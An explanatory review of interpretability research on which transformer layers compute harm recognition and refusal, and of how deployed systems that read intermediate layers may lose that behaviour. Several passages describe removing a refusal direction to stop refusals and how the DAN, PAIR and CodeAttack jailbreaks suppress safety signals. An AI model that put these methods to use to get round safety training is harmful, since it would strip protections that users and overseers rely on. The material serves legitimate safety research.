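# Where safety computation sits in a transformer, and which layers deployed systems use

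## Layers, safety behaviour and the point at which a system reads a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar blocks, or layers, typically a few dozen. Developers give chat models safety training so that they decline requests for help with, for example, a burglary or a nerve agent. The words of a refusal come from the output of the last layer.

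Many products built on language models never use the text the model generates, or generate it without running every layer. A search engine may take a vector from inside the model, some image generators take the states of a few middle layers, and software on a laptop may skip the upper layers to save time. Whether such a system keeps any of the model's safety behaviour depends on which layers produce that behaviour and on how the rest of the system uses their results.

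### From prompt to next token

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table supplies a starting vector for each token. The vector then passes through the layers in order, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two Qwen models, in which the residual stream is a list of 1,536 numbers per token for the smaller model and 3,584 for the larger.

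Each layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions, so that the state at the end of "How do I pick a lock?" can come to reflect the whole question. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network with one nonlinear step in the middle) then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

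$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Because each step only adds to the stream, the state at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A system that reads a 28-layer model at layer 14 therefore gets the contributions of only the first 14 layers.

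At the top of the model, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last state into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the only possible tokens were "I", "Sure" and "The", with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. It produces a refusal in the same way, as a series of tokens that begins "I cannot".

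Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in older models and found that the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. Changes to the first layer ruined the predictions, but changes to the middle layers did little harm. They proposed that early layers assemble words from fragments, the next ones build up features of the text, and the second half of the stack converts those features into a prediction. However, they tested the models on ordinary prose and web pages, where refusals are very rare, so a model could lose most of its refusals and still score well on this measure.

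### What safety training changes

Safety training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on example responses. For a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$, this training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the full model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning usually follows: the model writes a response and a grader scores it. In the method that *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sets out, for example, the score falls with the severity of unsafe content and otherwise rises with helpfulness.

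Both stages judge text, which comes from the last layer. A person or a grading model can tell whether an answer explains how to make a weapon, but nobody has a ready-made label for what the 1,536 numbers at layer 14 should be. The training signal travels back through the model and changes the weights of every layer, but nothing in the objective requires the state at layer 14 to yield a refusal if the computation stops there. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) adds such a requirement for recurrent-depth models, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, by putting a safety loss on the output at several loop counts instead of only the last.

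Researchers partly understand what the usual training does inside a model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their trained counterparts. Training did not systematically make it easier for a classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal representations. The paper also measured how far each layer's additions shifted the model's scores from words of compliance to words of refusal. For the MLPs, the difference in this shift between harmful and harmless prompts grew with training in all 18 pairs. So the base models already carried information about harm, and training mostly linked that information to refusal.

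One weakness of that comparison is that the refusal measure passes every intermediate state through the final unembedding. Barez and colleagues point out that the unembedding is suited to states in the last layer's format, and earlier states may have a different one. The measure could therefore miss computation in early layers that contributes to a refusal but is represented differently.

### Depth in layers and depth in tokens

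Much of the safety literature uses "shallow" to refer to token positions in the response, not layers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call a model's alignment shallow when safety training has changed its probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the response. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. Conversely, starting a safety-trained model's answer with the opening tokens of a harmful one raised the rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50 percent.

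Their explanation is that the training data lacks examples that start to help with a crime and then break off to refuse, because human writers do not produce them. Reinforcement learning does not supply them either, because it scores only what the model itself writes, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that training methods penalise departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few tokens.

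Later papers use the word in the same sense. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) re-inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer, which triggers refusals far into the text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to write an assessment of the request before committing to a decision. In both methods, every token still passes through every layer.

Qi and colleagues' finding concerns which tokens of a response carry the safety behaviour, while this section concerns how many layers the computation needs. A model can be shallow in their sense and still need all its layers to produce the "I" that opens a refusal. A model stopped halfway through its layers might fail on that first token even without any trick in the prompt. If the first few tokens settle whether the model refuses, a system that runs every layer for those tokens and uses fewer layers afterwards should preserve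 refusals better than one that uses fewer from the start.

### Probes and AUC

To find out what a layer's state contains, researchers train a probe on it. A probe is a small classifier, most often a linear one:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. To probe for harm, the researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, without changing it, and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The researcher then fits the probe to some of the prompts and scores it on the others. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of how readable harmfulness is at each depth.

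The usual measure is AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is calculated without a cut-off, but a filter in a real product needs one, and a good AUC doesn't show how many harmless requests a given cut-off would block.

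A probe can also score highly without detecting harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are about explosives and the harmless ones about cookery, it may have learned to recognise topics. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, guard against this by including a prompt set whose harmful and harmless halves cover the same topics. As another check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its high score reflects its own capacity to fit data.

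### The difference-of-means direction

There is a simpler way to find a pattern that separates two groups of prompts. Average the states of the harmful prompts, average the states of the harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Real states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts have states (3, 5) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 4), and two harmless prompts have states (0, 1) and (2, −1), with mean (1, 0). The difference between the means is $r$ = (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

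Now take a new harmful prompt with state (5, 5) and a new harmless one with state (3, −1). The component of each along $\hat r$ is the dot product: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the first, and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 for the second. Cosine similarity divides this by the length of the state, so that it measures angle alone:

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

It comes to 0.99 for the harmful state, which points almost exactly along $r$, and 0.32 for the harmless one.

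Two edits follow from this. The first removes the component along the direction, an operation known as ablation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

The harmful state becomes (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the harmless one becomes (2.4, −1.8). Both now have zero component along $\hat r$. The means of the two original groups, which were 5 apart, both become (0.64, −0.48). The second edit, steering, adds $r$ instead. This changes the harmless state to (6, 3) and raises its component from 1 to 6, close to the harmful prompt's 7.

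### Why a readable signal need not drive behaviour

A successful probe shows that information is present in a state, but not that later layers use it. Belinkov (2021) identified this as a main limitation of the method in *Probing Classifiers*. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany harm.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what affects the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer false to true statements and vice versa, then split the hidden states from which a probe reads truth into thousands of features. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped about 6 percent of its answers. Removing features that the probe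 weighted heavily and to which the answer was also sensitive flipped up to 27 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

The layer where a probe reads information most accurately may not be the layer where that information affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch in a vision model trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the states of object patches, but those states had no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches did influence the answer, although a probe could hardly read the count from them.

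Ablation and steering directly test whether a model uses a direction. If removing the direction stops a behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour, the direction helps cause it. The best-known case is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference of means at every layer, at the token positions just after the user's request, and kept the candidate direction that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga, which a model declined because it said yoga can be dangerous.

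This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, but it has limits for questions of depth. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer but removed it at all of them, so the removal does not show which layer the refusal depended on. They also found the direction by comparing harmful with harmless prompts. Safety-trained models refuse most harmful prompts, so this comparison mixes recognising harm with refusing. Azizi and colleagues instead subtracted the mean state for prompts the model complied with from the mean state for prompts it refused, which is closer to measuring refusal.

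Editing a model's internal state can also have side effects. Moving the state far enough in any direction may break the model, so Azizi and colleagues compare steering with adding a random vector of the same length. Removing a direction carries the same risk. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the edited state may be meaningless, and reports one model that produced nonsense as a result. A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and these directions share a large component. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may still be using the information, because other parts of it may hold a second copy.

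### Where deployed systems read the model

Early exit means producing a token from an intermediate layer. In Kaplan's version, a small trained adapter converts the state at, say, layer 14 of 28 into the format the unembedding takes as input. If the most likely token's probability exceeds a threshold, the system emits that token; otherwise it runs the remaining layers. Computing later tokens requires the stored states of earlier ones at every layer, but the skipped layers have stored none, so the system has to estimate them. With truncation, the last layers never run for any token.

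Estimates of how much a system can skip differ widely. Kaplan found that on arithmetic word problems 96 percent of tokens could exit at half depth when 90 percent of the early tokens had to be ones the full model might plausibly have chosen. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) found that Llama2-7B could skip 4.69 percent of its layer computation, and the newer Llama3-8B only 0.18 percent, with accuracy losses held to about 5 percent on a test of general knowledge. Part of the difference is that Wei and colleagues applied the model's own unembedding to the intermediate states, without a trained adapter.

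Kaplan's more favourable figure also overstates how well the method works. Three models that each solved sixty problems when run in full solved between 10 and 28 of them with early exit, in the setting with the best per-token score. A few wrong tokens are enough to spoil a calculation. Since refusal also depends on a few tokens, a high rate of agreement with the full model is weak evidence that early exit preserves refusals.

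Stopping early is simpler in a recurrent-depth model, which repeats the update $h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$ with the same weights each time. An output head reads the state after the last loop, so running two loops instead of four lets it read an earlier state without changing the weights or adding an adapter.

Other systems use a language model without generating text. Image generators often use one to encode the user's description, and they differ in which layers they read. According to *ImageTTS* (2026), the image model FLUX.2-klein joins the states from layers 9, 18 and 27 of a Qwen3 language model. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that takes only the last layer, and *GRAN-TED* (2025) favours an average over all layers. Safety monitors can be designed to stop early. The detector of harmful agent behaviour in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reads a probe at layer 22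 of a 36-layer model, so the fourteen layers above it can be removed.

| What the system uses | Where it reads | What receives the output |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Last layer, for every token | A person or program that reads the words |
| Early exit | An intermediate layer, sometimes chosen token by token | The same text stream, as if the token came from the last layer |
| Fewer loops | The state after a reduced number of loops | The usual output head, which produces text |
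| Pooled embedding | Often the last layer, averaged over tokens or taken at the final token | A search index that compares vectors, usually by cosine similarity |
| Stacked middle-layer states | Several layers, such as 9, 18 and 27, joined together | An image generator that draws from them |
| Probe score | One chosen layer, such as 22 of 36 | A rule that blocks, flags or ignores the request |

Two questions apply to every row: whether the model has computed the safety-relevant signal by the readout layer, and whether the system that receives the output responds to that signal.

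A safety "signal" can mean that the model recognizes a harmful request or that it is set to refuse one, and a layer may have the first without the second. At an early exit, the state might already separate harmful from harmless requests but contain little that would make "I cannot" the most likely next words, so the model would go on to answer. A probe at the same layer needs only the recognition, and its operator can block the request whether or not the model would have refused it.

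The image generator's language model could have computed everything that leads to a refusal by layer 27, but the generator learned to turn the model's states into pictures, and no picture naturally corresponds to "I can't help with that". Unless someone has trained it to react to such states, the generator will most likely draw what the prompt describes. A search index has even fewer ways to respond, because it ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Probes and interventions on the language model can settle whether it has computed what leads to a refusal. Finding out whether the complete system acts on it requires sending the system harmful requests and checking its outputs.

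## Where chat models recognise harm and where they decide to refuse

Much of the work on how chat models refuse builds on the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024. Their experiment gives a rough answer about depth, because they had to choose which layer to take the direction from. They considered only directions that, on harmless prompts, made refusal more likely than not when added and barely changed the model's predictions when removed. Of these, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful prompts.

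The layer that gave the best direction varied widely between models. It was layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2-70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen-72B. In ten of the 13 models, it was between 37 and 65 percent of the way through the network.

Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search because a direction found there might only raise the score of the word "I". Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing "I" without changing the computation that leads up to it. Their results therefore cannot show how much refusal depends on the late layers, but they do show that adding a direction at a single middle layer can start a refusal. In Llama-3-8B, they added it at layer 12, and the remaining 20 layers turned it into "I cannot".

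### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A direction found by comparing harmful with harmless prompts mixes recognising harm with refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by examining harmful prompts that models answer and harmless prompts that they refuse.

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the start of the assistant's turn. When Zhao and colleagues removed only those tokens, models refused far fewer harmful requests. They therefore compared the hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

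Zhao and colleagues compared a model's hidden states at the end of the request and at the end of the chat template. At each position they formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, the states instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama-2 the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

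Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

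A reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may only bring out words that express refusal in context, rather than make the model decline.

Harmfulness is also hard to measure at the last token of the request. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the token ending the instruction explained the projections onto such a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If most of the harmless prompts in a data set end in a full stop and most of the harmful ones don't, a difference of means at that position will pick up punctuation. Harmful requests that a model accepts would then cluster with the ones it refuses because both tend to lack a full stop.

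The steering test is less exposed to this problem, since a direction for full stops should not change a model's answers about harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding the harm direction flipped 33 percent of replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter version that matched the length of the added vector and used random vectors for comparison. The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama-3.1.

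If recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate processes, a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A filter that used only the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2 correctly classified 75 percent of persuasion-style jailbreaks, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

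### From attention to the MLPs

To find which parts of a layer carry out the safety computation, Weng and colleagues compared what attention and the MLP each add to the residual stream in their 18 pairs of base and safety-trained models. The models come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

In all 36 models, probes trained on the attention additions alone separated harmful from harmless prompts better than probes trained on the MLP additions alone, averaged over the layers. The gap was widest in the early layers. Probes on the whole residual stream just before and just after each addition showed that early attention raised the AUC, while the MLPs left it about the same or lowered it slightly. An MLP's addition can contain plenty of information about harm without raising the AUC, because the stream already holds the same information.

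To measure refusal, they passed each state $h$ through the model's final normalisation and unembedding, which gives a score $z$ for every token. They then compared a set $\mathcal R$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $\mathcal C$ typical of compliance:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

"Refusal writing" is the change in RES across one addition. Suppose each set has a single token, "I" for refusal and "Sure" for compliance. If their scores on harmful prompts are 1 and 2 before an MLP and 4 and 2 after it, RES goes from −1 to 2, so the MLP has written 3 units of refusal. If the same MLP writes 0.5 units on harmless prompts, its harm-selective writing is the difference, 2.5. Subtracting the harmless figure excludes refusal writing that occurs on every prompt and so isn't a response to harm.

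Safety training strengthened this selective writing by the MLPs in every pair, as the previous section described. It also shifted the writing towards later layers. The last quarter of the layers contributed 23 percent of the positive MLP writing in the median base model and 64 percent in the median safety-trained model. The change was fairly specific to refusal. Relative to 16 comparison vocabularies, the MLPs' preference for refusal words rose from 1.10 times to 4.20 times.

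The evidence that safety training concentrates refusal writing in the late layers is weaker than the evidence that it increases the amount written. Those figures compare safety-trained models in their chat templates with base models that had none. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text. The MLPs still wrote more refusal after training in all six pairs, but the share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 25 to 23 percent, and the strongest layer moved from about layer 23 to about layer 18 of 32. Some of the late writing may therefore depend on the template, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' observation that models refuse less without it.

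One experiment tested whether the attention signal leads to refusal by pairing harmful and harmless prompts. Copying what attention added in the harmful run into the harmless run, at the position just before the answer, raised Gemma4-12B's refusals on 100 harmless prompts from 14 to 58. Keeping the copied attention but resetting selected later MLPs to what they had added in the original harmless run brought refusals back down to 16. In Qwen3-8B, refusals rose from 11 to 39 and fell back to 14. In the other direction, copying attention from harmless prompts made Gemma4-12B comply with 22 harmful requests instead of 4, and resetting the MLPs reduced this to 5.

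These effects are large and occur in the order that the probes suggested, but their size varies between models. The route exists in Qwen3.5-9B but is much weaker. That model refused 29 harmless prompts both before and after the copying, and resetting the MLPs undid only 11 to 19 percent of the change in its refusal score, compared with 65 to 87 percent in Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B. The effect also does not depend entirely on a few particular MLPs. In Gemma4-12B, resetting a random selection of later MLPs blocked nearly as much of the effect as resetting the chosen ones. In Qwen3-8B, it blocked less than half as much.

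### Models that reason before answering

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before the visible answer, so a refusal could form at more than one point. Weng and colleagues studied this in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. At every point sampled, probes could detect that the original request was harmful, although less well in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. The MLPs contributed little to refusal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning. Just before the first token of the answer, their total contribution across all layers jumped to a median of 16.8, compared with 13.9 at the same point with reasoning switched off.

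So refusal writing is tied to the start of the answer, whether or not any reasoning precedes it. The reasoning can still affect whether the model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson gave the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B opening lines of analysis and let it continue. Lines that made a harmless request look suspicious produced refusals in all seven cases. Lines that made a harmful request look acceptable produced compliance in six out of ten cases, and in five out of ten on a repeat. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the prompt alone doesn't determine whether such a model refuses.

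A system that varies the number of layers from token to token could run fewer layers during the reasoning and all of them from the start of the answer. This would keep the step where the MLPs write most of the refusal. The model could still comply with a harmful request if the reasoning produced with fewer layers led it to do so.

### The angle between the two directions

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer, as groundwork for a training method that couples the two. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues.

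In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and is lowest in layers 20 to 28. At a cosine of 0.9, moving a state one unit along the harmfulness direction also moves it 0.9 units along the refusal direction, compared with only 0.1 units at a cosine of 0.1. A jailbreak can therefore suppress refusal in the late layers with less effect on the model's recognition of harm.

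Arditi and colleagues also found their best "refusal direction" at layer 12, in the closely related Llama-3-8B. If the two models behave alike, that direction came from the depth where refusal and harmfulness are hardest to tell apart, so removing it may have interfered with both.

Chua and colleagues examined how three jailbreaks affect the harmfulness and refusal signals in layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. PAIR, which rewrites the request until the model complies, suppressed harmfulness but not refusal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both. The PAIR result is hard to explain simply, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

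They also averaged the states over the first 32 tokens of the response, where the harmfulness signal came back strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. The signal could therefore appear during the response even when the prompt had not triggered it, but by then the model was already complying.

Qwen2.5-7B doesn't follow the Llama pattern. Its cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, rising slightly in the middle and more sharply at the very end. Chua and colleagues compare five model families and list Qwen among those whose prompt directions are more entangled, which is hard to reconcile with such low values. The Llama pattern is clearer, but the cosine still cannot show which layer the refusal depends on, because a difference of means exists at every layer, whether or not the model uses it there.

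### What the refusal depends on

A model could refuse a request because it classifies the request as morally wrong in a broad sense, or because it detects a much narrower cue. Reblitz-Richardson tested which by swapping information between requests.

The experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of closely matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgements. It copied internal activity from one request into the run on the other, and measured how far this shifted the model towards or away from refusal. It then repeated the copying with only part of the activity, limited to directions associated with moral content. These came from comparing moral with neutral text in three data sets. For $k$ such directions, the quantity of interest is

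$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift when copying only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift when copying everything}}$$

The same calculation, done for the model's verdict on whether something is right or wrong, gives a comparison.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift in moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of the shift in refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

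As Reblitz-Richardson copied across more moral directions in OLMo-3, the model's judgement shifted with them, but its refusal stopped changing after the first three. Copying a single harm direction produced 0.33 of the shift in refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model's refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of what it represents about right and wrong. About three quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral directions.

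The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because it comes from only 42 pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo-3 is also an odd choice for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17 percent of the most severe requests in one test.

The result fits what happens during training. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from many stages, and its moral directions had nearly reached their final pretraining form well before safety training began. But a refusal direction computed in the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the one in the finished chat model. So the base model could already represent moral content, and later training built most of the refusal mechanism. Weng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about harmfulness using a quite different method.

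In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions at layer 12 produced 0.85 of the shift in refusal and 0.79 of the shift in judgement, while a single harm direction produced 0.59. Refusal in this model seems to draw on moral content broadly. Removing its refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 60 percent, whereas the same edit lowered OLMo-3's accuracy by only two points. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell between those of the other two models, but there were too few pairs to say more.

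In the Llama experiments, Reblitz-Richardson consistently reduced refusal by replacing harmful content with harmless content below layer 15. At layer 16 the replacement no longer had a consistent effect, although adding harmful content there still increased refusal. This suggests that by halfway through Llama's layers, the decision to refuse has been made and no longer depends on the information that led to it. OLMo-3 still responded to the replacement at the corresponding depth.

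### Eight languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English prompts. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, translated 7,745 questions about harmful or unethical uses of technology into seven other languages and looked for safety signals in every layer of three models.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. For each feature $s$, they calculated its mutual information with a label $y$ that records whether the model's response was harmful:

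$$\mathrm{MI}(s, y) = \sum_{s,y} p(s,y) \log \frac{p(s,y)}{p(s)\,p(y)}$$

If half of the responses are harmful, and a feature is active before all of those and no others, its mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If the feature is active equally often before harmful and harmless responses, its mutual information is zero.

In all three models, the early layers scored close to zero and the peaks came mostly in the last third of the layers. For English prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the features that predict harmful responses peaked at layer 19 and those that predict safe responses at layer 23. In Hindi the peaks were at layers 26 and 31, and in Chinese both were at layer 31, the last layer. In Vietnamese, the peak for safe responses came earlier than in English, at layer 14. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all the peaks fell in the last third, whatever the language.

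Edits can also work at layers other than these peaks. Upadhyaya and Sikdar edited Vietnamese safety features at layer 19, which was not the peak for Vietnamese in any of the models, and the share of harmful responses still fell by 1.9 to 6.3 percentage points. In Qwen, the edit also caused much of the output to stop being in Vietnamese. They attribute this to safety features that point in nearly the same directions as the features for the language itself.

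Safety features overlapped most between languages in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, below the layers where they were most informative. English shared the fewest safety features with the other languages in the late layers of all three models. A probe trained on English for use in other languages might therefore do better at a middle layer than at the late layer with the highest English score, though this would need testing.

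### Why the reported depths differ

The papers report very different depths, sometimes for the same model. The table gives a selection. Layer numbers can differ by one between papers because some start counting at the input to the first layer and others at its output.

| Model | Total layers | Measure | Reported depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Direction whose removal best stops refusal | Layer 12 | Arditi and colleagues |
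| Llama-2-70B | 80 | The same | Layer 21 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | The same | Layer 14 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Qwen-72B | 80 | The same | Layer 62 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Cosine of harmfulness and refusal directions | Highest near layer 12, lowest in layers 20–28 | Chua and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | The same | Low throughout, rising at the end | Chua and colleagues |
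| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Layer from which removing harmful content no longer lowers refusal consistently | Layer 16 | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Strongest refusal writing by an MLP, plain-text prompt | About layer 18 | Weng and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | The same | About layer 23 | Weng and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | The same | About layer 31 | Weng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Mutual information with the response, English | Layer 19 (harmful), 23 (safe) | Upadhyaya and Sikdar |
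| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | The same, seven other languages | Layers 26–31 (harmful), 14–31 (safe) | Upadhyaya and Sikdar |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | The same, all eight languages | Layers 21–26 (harmful), 21–27 (safe) | Upadhyaya and Sikdar |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | The same, all eight languages | Layers 28–40 (harmful), 33–38 (safe) | Upadhyaya and Sikdar |

Most of the disagreement over Llama-3.1-8B arises because the layer numbers refer to different things. The model could represent harm in its early layers, settle on refusing by layer 16 and raise the score of "I cannot" mainly after that. Weng and colleagues' measure would then point to later layers than Reblitz-Richardson's, because it passes every state through the unembedding and therefore detects a refusal only when the state encodes it in a form close to words.

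The same difference probably explains a disagreement about which parts of the layer matter. Weng and colleagues, who analyse the scores of words, credit the MLPs with most of the refusal writing. Reblitz-Richardson, who analyses an internal direction at the token where the decision forms, attributes only 30 percent of what builds up the refusal signal to MLPs in Llama, and 38 percent in OLMo-3.

The early probe results are harder to reconcile with the near-zero mutual information that Upadhyaya and Sikdar found in early layers. Two differences in method explain much of the discrepancy. Their label describes the model's response, so the features they call harm features predict whether the model will misbehave. Early layers may register a harmful request without yet carrying that information. They also scored features one at a time and kept the best five, whereas a probe combines weak evidence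 from thousands of numbers and can succeed even when no single feature is very informative. Their questions were also less blatantly harmful than most in the other studies, so recognising the harm may take more layers.

Locating a signal requires the token position as well as the layer. Zhao and colleagues, and later Chua and colleagues, measured harmfulness at the end of the request, before the template. Weng and colleagues took most of their measurements immediately before the answer, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar used the last token of the prompt. Attention can already have carried information forward from the request to these later positions, so a signal that appears in a late layer at the last token may have existed in a much lower layer at an earlier token.

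Results differ between languages and model families even when the method is the same. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's peaks for harmful responses in Llama range from layer 19 in English to layer 31 in Chinese. Across models, Arditi and colleagues' best layers range from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the way up. A developer who wants to stop a Qwen model at half depth, or attach a probe there, can't rely on a result from Llama and would have to measure the Qwen model in the languages its users write in.

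## Does a band of middle layers hold a model's safety?

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a chat model learns to tell malicious questions from normal ones in a few neighbouring middle layers, which they call "safety layers". If refusal depended on these layers, a developer would know which part of the model to protect during further training.

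### How the search for safety layers works

The first stage of the search compares hidden states. Li, Yao and colleagues gave four chat models 100 normal and 100 malicious questions and recorded each layer's output at the last token. They paired the questions at random and measured the cosine similarity of the two states in each pair, which they also expressed as an angle. What matters is how much wider the average angle is when one of the two questions is malicious:

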